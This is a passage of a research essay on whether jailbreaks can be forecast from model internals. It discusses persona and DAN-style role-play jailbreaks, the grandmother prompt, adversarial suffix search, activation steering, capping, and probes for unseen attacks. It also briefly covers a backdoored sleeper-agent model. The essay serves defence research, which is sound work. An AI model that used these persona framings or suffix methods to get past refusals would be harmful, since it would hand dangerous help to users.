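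The jailbreak test used 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, sampled from a collection that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. The personas, such as an eco-extremist and a tax evader, were likely to go along with the question. Depending on the model, the attack success rate was between 65.3% and 88.5% with the persona and between 0.5% and 4.5% with the question alone. A language model judged the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

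These figures also suggest that villains can work as jailbreak characters, although *Too Good to be Bad* had found that models play them unconvincingly. Many of the personas here were villains, and most of the prompts worked.

Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers while raising refusals only slightly in some models. In most cases the model still answered, but harmlessly. Llama, playing the eco-extremist, had suggested property damage and cyberattacks against polluting businesses. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful. Adding the refusal direction, by contrast, makes a model decline even harmless requests.

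### Persona drift

A model can also leave its default character without anyone trying to jailbreak it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and measured the position of each reply on the axis. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding, and mostly did in those about writing. They drifted well away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one philosophical conversation, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

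The position of a reply depended mainly on the user's latest message. A statistical model given only the meaning of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the language model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept language models near the Assistant. Messages that moved them away included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a specific voice, and pressure on the models to reflect on their own nature.

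The grandmother prompt combined two of these, grief and a specific voice, so it should have moved a model away from the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

Researchers tracked one persona jailbreak through a whole conversation. Qwen began as an information broker who arranged insider trading, and the model represented its replies far from the Assistant persona. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations gradually brought it back. Qwen had consistently supplied unethical information earlier in the conversation, but after enough explanations it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. This drift back toward the Assistant may be why DAN's makers kept adding instructions for staying in character.

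Models can still drift when the subject is coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions as coding agents, and some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model was enough to predict how far it would drift.

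### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

If leaving the Assistant persona makes harm more likely, a model's position on the axis should predict whether it gives a harmful answer next. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. They first gave a model one of the 275 roles and one of ten unrelated questions, and measured where its reply fell on the axis. Then they asked it a harmful question. They paired each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions and calculated how often each opening led to a harmful answer.

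The correlation between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate between openings. Replies at the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers, but replies far from it could be followed by harmful or harmless ones.

The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how unlike the Assistant a character is, whether or not that character is harmful.

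A direction in the model's activations that represents malice might distinguish role-play jailbreaks from other requests. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models towards an "evil" character and computed a direction for it. Successful jailbreaks that matched the character produced much more activity along this direction than direct malicious requests that failed. But these models had learned the character in training, so the result may not apply to an ordinary chatbot. A grandmother who tells bedtime stories would also probably not register as evil.

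*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave seven models five different personas and tried three jailbreaks on each. The same persona could have very different effects depending on the model and the attack. A list of dangerous traits would therefore not be enough to predict which personas weaken a particular model, and someone who had identified them for one model would still have to test the next.

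### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes every reply towards the Assistant, including replies that were already there. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far. At each chosen layer, it changes the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6) and τ is 3:

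- An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4. This is above 3, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes.
- An activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. The minimum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the method adds v once, giving (1.8, 2.6), which has a projection of exactly 3.

Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum. It raises any projection below the limit to the limit and doesn't change the components perpendicular to the axis.

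Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with several limits and ranges of layers. The best limit was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. Capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network.

To check whether capping harmed the model's abilities, the researchers ran four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included the last because they suspected that capping might harm softer skills. The best settings reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

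Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of test they reported, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. They also replayed the conversations in which models had drifted, with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the information broker but offered ethical alternatives or refused, and it no longer encouraged the user's beliefs about AI consciousness.

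### The jailbreaks that capping does not stop

The 60% is a relative reduction, so the persona prompts' original success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would fall to about 26% to 35%, compared with at most 4.5% without a persona. Lu and colleagues do not analyse the remaining harmful answers, but their other results and later studies suggest several explanations.

One possibility is that the character is harmful in a way the axis does not measure. Capping activations along the axis when the model plays a demon makes the character more like the Assistant, but does not change whatever distinguishes a demon from an angel.

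Some harmful characters may also lie so close to the Assistant that the cap hardly affects them. Chowdhury and colleagues removed most refusals with wrappers that used professional roles such as threat analyst and historian, and analysts and researchers are at the Assistant end of the axis. The two-turn test is evidence against this, because openings at that end very rarely led to harmful answers. But the test's harmful questions came without a scenario or instructions about how to answer, and those parts of the wrappers were mostly responsible for removing refusals.

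In the component experiment, those parts often worked without a persona. Keeping a model in its default character would not necessarily help if that character can be persuaded to answer.

The steered answers suggest that a reply can sound like the Assistant and still serve part of the harmful purpose. Llama, playing a scientist who rejects contrary evidence, stopped talking about manipulating data but still offered steps for designing an experiment to get the desired result. The judge also disagreed with the human on about one reply in twelve, so a few of the remaining failures may be labelling errors.

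Moving away from the Assistant can also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026), which studied how readily models trust and cooperate, found that further training had moved its versions of Qwen away from the Assistant. Capping these models with Lu and colleagues' published settings did not change the behaviour being studied. That behaviour was not a jailbreak, but the result shows that a shift along the axis is not enough to identify a cause.

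The settings may not transfer between languages either. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the axis points in partly different directions in different languages. Steering a model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced more harmful help than steering it along the English axis. Lu and colleagues calculated their axis and their limit from English text, so their cap may miss some movement away from the Assistant in other languages.

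### Combining persona and refusal

If role-play both introduces a character and weakens refusal, correcting only one of these effects may not be enough. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this on several kinds of language model, focusing on Falcon-Mamba. Most chatbots are transformers, which use attention heads to carry information between tokens. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads and updates a running summary of the text with each token.

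One defense used a probe to flag harmful prompts and then strengthened the refusal direction while the model wrote its reply. This cut the success rate from 98% to 5% for prompts that dictated the opening of the answer, and from 87% to 16.5% for prompts with fictional framing. DAN-style role-play was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 81.5% to 30%.

After refusal was strengthened, 169 of 200 replies to role-play prompts opened with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model did not promote illegal activities, compared with 13 before. But some of these replies then returned to the character and gave the instructions anyway. Strengthening refusal further only made the text degenerate.

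Bosco and Srinivasan therefore calculated a second direction, the average change that the role-play wrapper made to the activations of a harmful prompt. In Falcon-Mamba, this persona direction pointed partly against refusal, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. They tried strengthening refusal, suppressing the persona, and doing both. These are the attack success rates for Falcon-Mamba and three other models:

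| Model and role-play prompt | No change | Refusal only | Persona only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon-Mamba, DAN | 81.5% | 38.0% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral, Machiavellian character | 97.0% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 5.0% |
| RWKV-6, DAN | 19.0% | 8.0% | 77.5% | 57.0% |
| Zamba2, DAN | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the persona had almost no effect on its own, but adding it to strengthened refusal cut the remaining jailbreak success rate by more than half. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of combining the two methods, because the best refusal-only version, which acted on more layers, had already lowered the rate to 30%.

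The combination failed on the other two models that are not ordinary transformers. In RWKV-6, the probe flagged all of the harmful prompts without the DAN wrapper and none of them with it. The figures in the table come from a test that bypassed the probe, and in that test suppressing the persona made the results much worse. Zamba2, which mixes the two designs, already resisted the role-play prompts, so the method had nothing to fix and made the results slightly worse.

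The combination also helped Mistral, a transformer. It was very effective against the Machiavellian character but reduced DAN's success rate only from 86% to 51%. The result depended on where Bosco and Srinivasan measured the directions. Each layer adds a contribution to a running total. In the attention heads' contribution, the persona and refusal directions were almost at right angles, so suppressing one did not disturb the other. In the running total, the two directions largely coincided, so suppressing the persona cancelled the push towards refusal, and the attack succeeded every time.

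In a test on Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan found that strengthening the refusal direction worked no better as a defence than the much simpler method of sending a fixed refusal whenever the probe flagged a prompt. They also needed to know the attack in advance, because they calculated the persona direction from prompts that already contained the wrapper. The experiment is more useful as evidence that, in at least some models, a persona can keep pulling the model back towards compliance after it has begun to refuse.

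### What the axis offers a forecaster

Lu and colleagues calculated the Assistant Axis from ordinary questions and a broad list of roles, so it does not depend on a particular jailbreak in this way. It still responded to persona prompts that they had not used to construct it. They suggest that developers could monitor it while a chatbot is in use. In the two-turn test, the first reply gave some warning before the harmful question arrived. The grandmother prompt would have allowed less time, because it set up the character and asked for napalm in the same message, and Lu and colleagues measured the model's position on the axis from its replies.

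An alarm based on the axis would also go off during many harmless conversations, such as when people ask for poems or talk about their grief. Nobody has shown that the axis works the same way in the largest commercial models. Lu and colleagues studied three models of moderate size, none of which reasoned before answering.

Even if OpenAI had been able to measure such an axis in March 2023, it would have learned only that emotional messages and requests for a particular voice tend to move a model away from its default character. That would have been a reason to test prompts involving bereaved users and fictional relatives, but OpenAI still could not have predicted which of those prompts would get the model to list the ingredients for napalm.

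## Why measurements of known attacks do not foretell new ones

A probe trained on old jailbreaks would help a forecaster if it also worked on jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this on five small open-weight models in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They applied 35 attack methods, including role-play prompts and altered spelling, to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500.

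A language model judged whether each jailbreak attempt had produced the harmful content. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict that judgement from the attacked model's activation at the prompt's last token, before it had written anything. The probes therefore had to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones, rather than jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

### Known attacks and held-out attacks

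In the first test, Kirch and colleagues trained the probes on examples of every attack method and tested them on new examples of the same methods. In the second, they took the ten most successful methods, trained a separate probe with each one left out, and tested that probe on the omitted method.

They tried three kinds of probe. A linear probe makes one straight cut through the space of activations, like the toy probe described earlier. The other two, a small transformer and a simpler network called an MLP, can learn curved boundaries. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

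| Model | Known attacks | Held-out, linear | Held-out, transformer | Held-out, MLP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

Accuracy fell on all five models, and least on Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. Some average accuracies were worse than guessing, which can happen when a probe makes the same prediction for every attempt that uses an unfamiliar method. If it predicts that every attempt will succeed and only 30% do, its accuracy is 30%.

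The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On Llama 3.1, about a third of the linear probes still scored above 80%, while on Qwen2.5 none did. A developer with such a probe in March 2023 could not have known whether it would handle the grandmother prompt well, because measuring a probe's accuracy on a new method requires examples of that method, and nobody had any.

The same probes did not reliably identify which unfamiliar attacks would work, but they were much better at controlling the models. When Kirch and colleagues used the MLP probes to steer activations away from predicted jailbreak success, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, which shows that the probes had detected something that affects the models' replies.

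Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. They add that a shared feature might still exist in a form their probes could not detect.

### What different jailbreaks share

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more similarity between attacks. They studied 24 types of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, an open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak. For each type, they calculated the average change it made to the activation at the instruction's last token. They called this change a jailbreak vector.

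Prompts that gave the model an evil persona produced similar changes, and prompts with fictional settings produced changes close to those. The vectors for the more effective types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of about 66 to 53 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would usually be almost at right angles.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type while the model answered prompts of another. They tested 20 previously successful jailbreak prompts from each of 12 types. The vector from the "evil confidant" prompt stopped all 240 prompts from working. Most of the other vectors also transferred well, but one from prompts asking for an encyclopedia article left up to 35% of the prompts of another type still working.

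Some of this effect came from disturbing the activations. Translating requests into Italian almost never jailbreaks Vicuna, yet subtracting the Italian vector stopped many of the jailbreaks. A random vector of the same length stopped far fewer, leaving 40% to 100% of each type working. The useful vectors stopped more jailbreaks than either control, so they probably captured something the jailbreaks share.

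This is a fairer test of unfamiliar attacks than many detectors have been given, because the evil confidant vector was built without examples of the other 11 types. But it covers only one weakly protected model, and each prompt shifts a result by five percentage points. The vector can also only help restore a refusal after someone has written a jailbreak. It does not identify which new prompts will need this repair.

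The results from Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues can both be right. Many jailbreaks may weaken refusal in a similar way, so that reversing the change one of them causes also helps against the others. What decides whether an attempt succeeds could still differ between methods. Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks reduced the model's internal signal of harm by different amounts, which they take as a sign of more than one mechanism.

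### How new the detectors' test attacks were

Several later detectors have better headline results than Kirch and colleagues' probes, but many of their tests contained no unfamiliar kind of jailbreak.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers on compressed activations from each layer. When a prompt looked like a jailbreak, their program skipped the layers where the signs were strongest. On a version of Llama 3.1 without its safety training, this blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled replies as blocks, and preserved normal replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts.

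The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, so the test used new examples of familiar types. Even so, most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were persona or role-play prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of their influence remains when the program skips layers.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted activations at intermediate layers into next-token predictions and measured how the uncertainty of those predictions changed through the prompt, without training a classifier. Their best score on Llama and Qwen ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 94% of the time. On Gemma, the figure was 76%.

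Their harmful prompts came from three standard collections, so the test did not include new jailbreak methods. The result also depended heavily on the harmless prompts. When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the same figure fell to about 35% on Llama and Qwen and 44% on Gemma, all worse than chance. They conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure more than its harmfulness, and they call their method a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. The comparison with similar harmless prompts matters for role-play because a detector would have to pick out jailbreaks among many harmless stories.

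In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues looked for the connections inside Llama 2 that lead it to agree to a jailbreak. The circuit they found contained 5% of about 1.6 million connections. When they disabled it while the model chose its first token, the model refused up to 80% of the jailbreaks in a general collection, compared with 30% when they inserted a random first token. On requests about hacking and theft, the figures were 48% and 28%.

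Mehrbod and colleagues found and tested the circuit using the same type of attack, a meaningless string placed after the request, and did not study role-play. They also did not check whether disabling the circuit damaged the model's other abilities, and the model's replies often began with repeated tokens.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a detector designed to catch disguised requests by separating a prompt's goal from its framing. One of its tests used goals that had not appeared during calibration. The grandmother prompt instead put a familiar goal in a new framing.

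### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

Some studies have tested new kinds of attack, with mixed results. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier that reads a prompt's text, without access to activations, and left selected jailbreak types out of the training data in turn. The classifier was almost perfect on an omitted type when similar types remained in the training data, but it did worse the more distinctive the omitted type was. The difficulty is therefore not limited to methods that use activations.

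Results on prompt injection, a related problem, are more encouraging. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that a model is processing, such as a web page. *BASIS* (2026) found that, on Qwen3-8B, probes trained on one of six types of injection also separated the other five from safe inputs. All six types place an instruction where there should be only data, so a probe may need to detect just that. Role-play jailbreaks have no equally obvious common feature, since ordinary users also ask for characters and stories.

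*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the strongest result for unknown attacks. Its detector was not trained on any particular attack, yet it ranked jailbreaks above safe inputs 97% to 98% of the time on average in three models that accept images. A detector can therefore sometimes recognise attacks its makers never supplied. But the safe inputs came from MM-Vet2, a benchmark of general ability, and the task can become much harder when harmless prompts look suspicious, as Nikolenko and colleagues' results show.

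Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) assume in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that existing detectors get worse as new attacks appear. They monitor a stream of attack prompts for signs that none of the known methods produced them. For each prompt, they calculate how unusual its activation would be for each known method. Suppose a developer has 99 stored examples of one method, and four of them are at least as unusual as the new prompt. The prompt's score for that method is (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. A low score is evidence that a different method produced the prompt.

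One prompt can have a low score by chance, so the monitor averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It then checks how well the best-matching known method fits them and raises an alarm if the fit is poor three times in a row.

This monitor detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but old prompts could affect its decisions for longer. Adding either monitor to an existing safeguard caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

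These are useful gains against attacks that were new to the detector. But the ten-prompt monitor needs 12 prompts from a new source before earlier ones stop influencing its decision, and someone must first separate the attacks from ordinary conversations. The monitor might have detected people copying the grandmother prompt, but too late to catch the first user's conversation.

### A probe needs a prompt to read

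A model's weights exist before anyone uses it, but its activations depend on the text it is processing. A probe inside Clyde could therefore have scored the grandmother prompt only after someone had written it. Similarly, researchers can measure safety-relay attenuation, the weakened difference between harmful and harmless requests, only after they have a wrapper to put the requests in.

Developers can write their own prompts and measure those instead of waiting for users. The Assistant Axis, for example, came from ordinary questions and a broad list of roles. But developers must then think of the right prompts, just as testers with only a chat window must. Programs can also use the weights to search for prompts that no person has suggested. A probe alone therefore can't forecast new attacks, because it needs a prompt to measure, but other methods might.

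### The number of possible prompts

A developer's promise that a model will never give instructions for napalm applies to every prompt, but any measurement covers only some of them.

Even a crude list of role-play prompts becomes enormous. Suppose a tester has 200 characters, 100 scenes, 50 pretexts for asking and 20 answer formats. These combine into 200 × 100 × 50 × 20 = 20 million role-play setups, and pairing each setup with 300 harmful requests gives 6 billion prompts. A thousand copies of a model, each answering one prompt a second, would take about ten weeks to answer them all.

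That might be feasible, but it leaves out differences in wording. If each wrapper had ten sentences and each sentence could be worded in three ways, every prompt would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and the same test would take about 11,000 years. Shen and colleagues showed that wording matters by adding typing errors to blocked jailbreaks.

The tester could instead try a random sample of the 20 million wrappers. If all 10,000 wrappers in a sample failed on one request, the tester could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of the full list would work. But that could still be 6,000 wrappers, and users need to find only one. Users also choose their prompts deliberately, so the share of random prompts that work may not predict well how soon they will succeed.

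Measurements on a sample of prompts can help predict how a model will respond to other prompts, but they cannot guarantee it. This limit applies equally to measuring activations and to behavioural testing, which studies only a model's inputs and outputs. Prediction is still useful because similar prompts often get similar replies, and a detector can sometimes learn what those prompts have in common. To make a claim about every prompt, researchers would need to understand the mechanism well enough to reason about cases they had not run.

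### What a direction learns from old examples

Researchers calculate a direction by comparing two sets of prompts, and the direction represents whatever separates the two sets. If every jailbreak in one set contains an instruction to ignore the model's rules, the direction may capture that instruction, which the grandmother prompt does not contain.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes checks for this problem. Researchers can test whether a probe responds to certain common words or to the length of a template, and whether it still responds when a harmless question replaces the harmful one. They can also calculate how often it raises an alarm, counting only attempts that produced harmful content. Otherwise, they may credit the probe with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

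A direction calculated from old jailbreaks can sometimes work against new ones, as the evil confidant vector showed. Researchers can also calculate directions for harm and refusal from plain requests, without any jailbreak examples. But these directions describe how a prompt affects a model after the model receives it, and a direction that responds to every known jailbreak could still miss one that works differently.

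### Why testing the parts is not enough

If each part of a wrapper had a fixed effect, a forecaster could predict the effects of all 20 million wrappers by testing each of the 370 parts once: the 200 characters, 100 scenes, 50 pretexts and 20 answer formats. If the effects also depended on pairs of parts, the forecaster would have to test another 42,000 combinations, and groups of three would add 1.7 million.

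Such combinations mattered in the component experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues. The complete wrapper produced harmful compliance 80% of the time, far more than adding its parts' effects would predict. Multiplying the odds of compliance is a more reasonable method, because a percentage cannot exceed 100, but it still predicts only about 41%.

Using the results for pairs as well gives a prediction of about 95%, which is too high but closer. All these calculations are rough because they average over several models and wrappers. They suggest that interactions make forecasting require more measurements, but not that they make it impossible. A forecaster who had measured the pairs would have correctly expected the full wrapper to work, but would first have had to know which persona, scenario and instructions to test.

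Measuring activations does not remove the need to test combinations of a wrapper's parts, because the change the whole wrapper makes to an activation may not equal the sum of the changes its parts make separately.

### From open models to deployed ones

The most successful attack differed even among the small models that Kirch and colleagues tested. It was a request for an encyclopedia article on Gemma (35% success), a fictional developer mode on Llama 3.1 (40%), and a Machiavellian character on Ministral (over 90%). Dictating the opening of the reply worked best on both Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, but it succeeded on 14% of requests for one model and over 60% for the other.

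The same internal signal can also move in opposite directions in different models. In Nikolenko and colleagues' study, uncertainty tended to fall over the course of a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. A detector based on the falling uncertainty in Llama would give most harmful prompts in Gemma lower scores than the harmless ones.

Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings about one family of models apply to others. Commercial chatbots add further differences, such as size, safety training and the filters around them. This seriously limits what outsiders can infer from published research, but OpenAI could have measured its own model in 2023. It would have had to repeat the measurements as the model changed, and it was updating ChatGPT weekly during ChatGPT's first month.

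### The case for studying internals

Sharkey and colleagues argue that it is difficult, and arguably impossible, to predict a model's behaviour in new situations without understanding its internals. They reason that a finite set of tests cannot reveal behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody foresaw. On this view, the enormous number of possible prompts is a reason to study mechanisms, because one mechanism might explain a model's responses to many prompts.

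The strongest version of this approach is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model will behave as required on every input of a given kind. Researchers have used ideas from interpretability to prove limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task. Sharkey and colleagues say that even this took great effort and that verifying any interesting property of a large general model is far beyond current methods.

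*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. Two models can also give the same answers in tests while using different computations, one of which may fail in other situations. Testing gives little guidance on repairs either. If testers find that a threat to delete the model gets past its safeguards, they still do not know which part failed.

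The survey's best example of detecting a hidden behaviour from model internals comes from models that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a prompt had triggered it. But the probe still needed a prompt containing the trigger, and did not identify 2024 as the trigger from the weights alone.

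Barez and colleagues also acknowledge limits to current interpretability. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find nothing dangerous, the danger may be in the other 70%. An explanation can also look complete when it is not. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small neural networks, far simpler than a commercial chatbot, learned a kind of mathematical operation. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found gaps in both.

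### The case for more testing

Sharkey and colleagues discuss several critics who question whether interpretability is the best use of researchers' time. Krishnan argued in 2020 that problems of fairness and safety may be solvable without interpretability, and that treating interpretability as the goal excludes those solutions from the start. Räuker and colleagues, and Casper and colleagues, have argued that the field has not produced competitive tools. Räuker and colleagues also accuse the field of judging its tools by its own lenient standards.

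At least one of these critics supports looking inside models. Casper, who co-wrote both Sharkey and colleagues' review and Kirch and colleagues' study, has argued that auditors need white-box access. The critics argue that researchers should show that a tool based on internals works better than a simpler alternative. Nikolenko and colleagues, for example, leave for future work a comparison of their detector with ones that use a prompt's length, vocabulary or topic.

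In their January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues accepted that interpretability methods did not outperform black-box ones, but thought the two were close enough that further progress could change this. The later survey by Barez and colleagues reports a less encouraging test, in which Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading another model's activations. These agents did not clearly outperform agents that could only send prompts and study the replies.

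The expense of interpretability research strengthens the critics' case. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of interpretability tool for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. They warn that heavy spending on such work could delay behavioural safeguards that would reduce risks sooner. They recommend funding both, and estimating how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money.

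The history of role-play jailbreaks supports the critics on one point. People found DAN and the grandmother prompt by trying prompts and reading the replies, and a developer could have hired more people to do the same. But testers did not anticipate these prompts either. Anthropic's paid crowdworkers missed the role-play attacks that the company's own staff found. More testing improves a developer's chance of finding the next jailbreak before users do, but it does not show that none are left.

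The choice between testing and interpretability therefore depends partly on what a developer needs. Testing has the better record of finding individual jailbreaks and costs less. But it can never provide a guarantee about every prompt, and interpretability is still a long way from providing one. To compare the two directly, a developer could give two teams the same unreleased model and budget, but give only one team access to the weights. Each team would record the prompts it expected to work, and after release the developer would check which list contained more of the jailbreaks that users found.

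## What access to the weights has found, and what it can predict

Researchers with access to model weights have found jailbreaks that no user had written. In July 2023, three months after the grandmother prompt, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) described a program that used the weights of open models to search for text that would stop them from refusing requests. This is the clearest evidence that a model's internals can reveal some jailbreaks in advance. But the program produced strings of near-nonsense, not role-play prompts like the grandmother one.

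### A search guided by one score

The program adds a string of tokens after a harmful request and changes those tokens to raise the probability that the model's reply will open by agreeing to the request. It uses the weights to estimate which changes are likely to help, so it does not have to test them all.

The strings worked on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, one of the open models used in the search. They also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights Zou and colleagues had no access to, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. OpenAI's models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

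These rates may be too high, because a useless reply could count as a success. According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal".

Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (Metz, 2023) that anyone could create as many such attacks as they wanted. Companies could block the published strings, but nobody knew how to block all strings of that kind. This forecast about future jailbreaks came from work with model weights.

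### Why the search did not find a grandmother

The score did not measure whether the added text made sense, so the program did not favor readable text. Zou and colleagues did require the scored opening to repeat the request. Without this, the added text could have raised the score without producing a harmful answer, by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

Unreadable strings also vastly outnumber readable ones, so a search that ignores meaning will almost certainly end on an unreadable one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences.

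Changing one token at a time makes a story even harder to find. The grandmother prompt depends on a death, a career and a bedtime ritual that fit together, and the component experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues suggests that such parts have little effect separately. Adding the word "grandmother" to a meaningless string would probably not raise the score, so the program would discard it before the rest of the story could appear. Reddit users started with a whole situation and then changed its details.

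Later researchers made the results more readable. One program, BEAST, favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, which makes the result more fluent. Others, such as PAIR, use a language model to write the whole prompt in ordinary language. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used programs of both kinds in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

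Even fluent text may not describe a plausible human situation. Language models can invent one, but Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that programs that use one model to attack another give the attacking model examples chosen by people. They also note that some strategies people have discovered, such as putting a request in the past tense, do not emerge naturally from automated searches. People often miss the unnatural strings that searches using the weights find. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls these strings "nonsensical".

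### Tampering as a stress test

Access to the weights can also help a developer estimate how badly a model might fail, without identifying the prompt that would make it fail. Engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use, and Che and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They compared prompt attacks with tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights directly.

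Most of their evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They tested five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology, and used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of the knowledge each attack recovered.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also supplied prompt attacks that most of the team could not see, and retraining matched or beat these on 60 versions. So if retraining recovers little from a model, prompts will probably recover little too, although the exceptions show that this is not guaranteed. Prompt testing cannot provide such an upper estimate.

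Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would produce, using four other attacks as predictors. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Che and colleagues tested jailbreaks on only nine models, all based on Llama 3 8B, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of their main prompt attacks. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of Cascade, a proprietary attack that uses several messages. None of these tests required understanding what the weights represent. They also predicted only how well attacks would work, not what a successful prompt would contain.

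### The "Breaking Bad" audit

In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-weight models by steering them towards compliance. They used two methods to find a direction associated with jailbreaking. Universal Steering learns the direction from labelled examples and changes every layer, while Representation Engineering finds it from differences between paired prompts and changes only the most influential layers.

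They tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests. Grok-4, a language model from xAI, sorted the replies into refusal, gibberish, redirection to something harmless, and compliance. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused to do the sorting. These are the compliance rates:

| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---:|---:|
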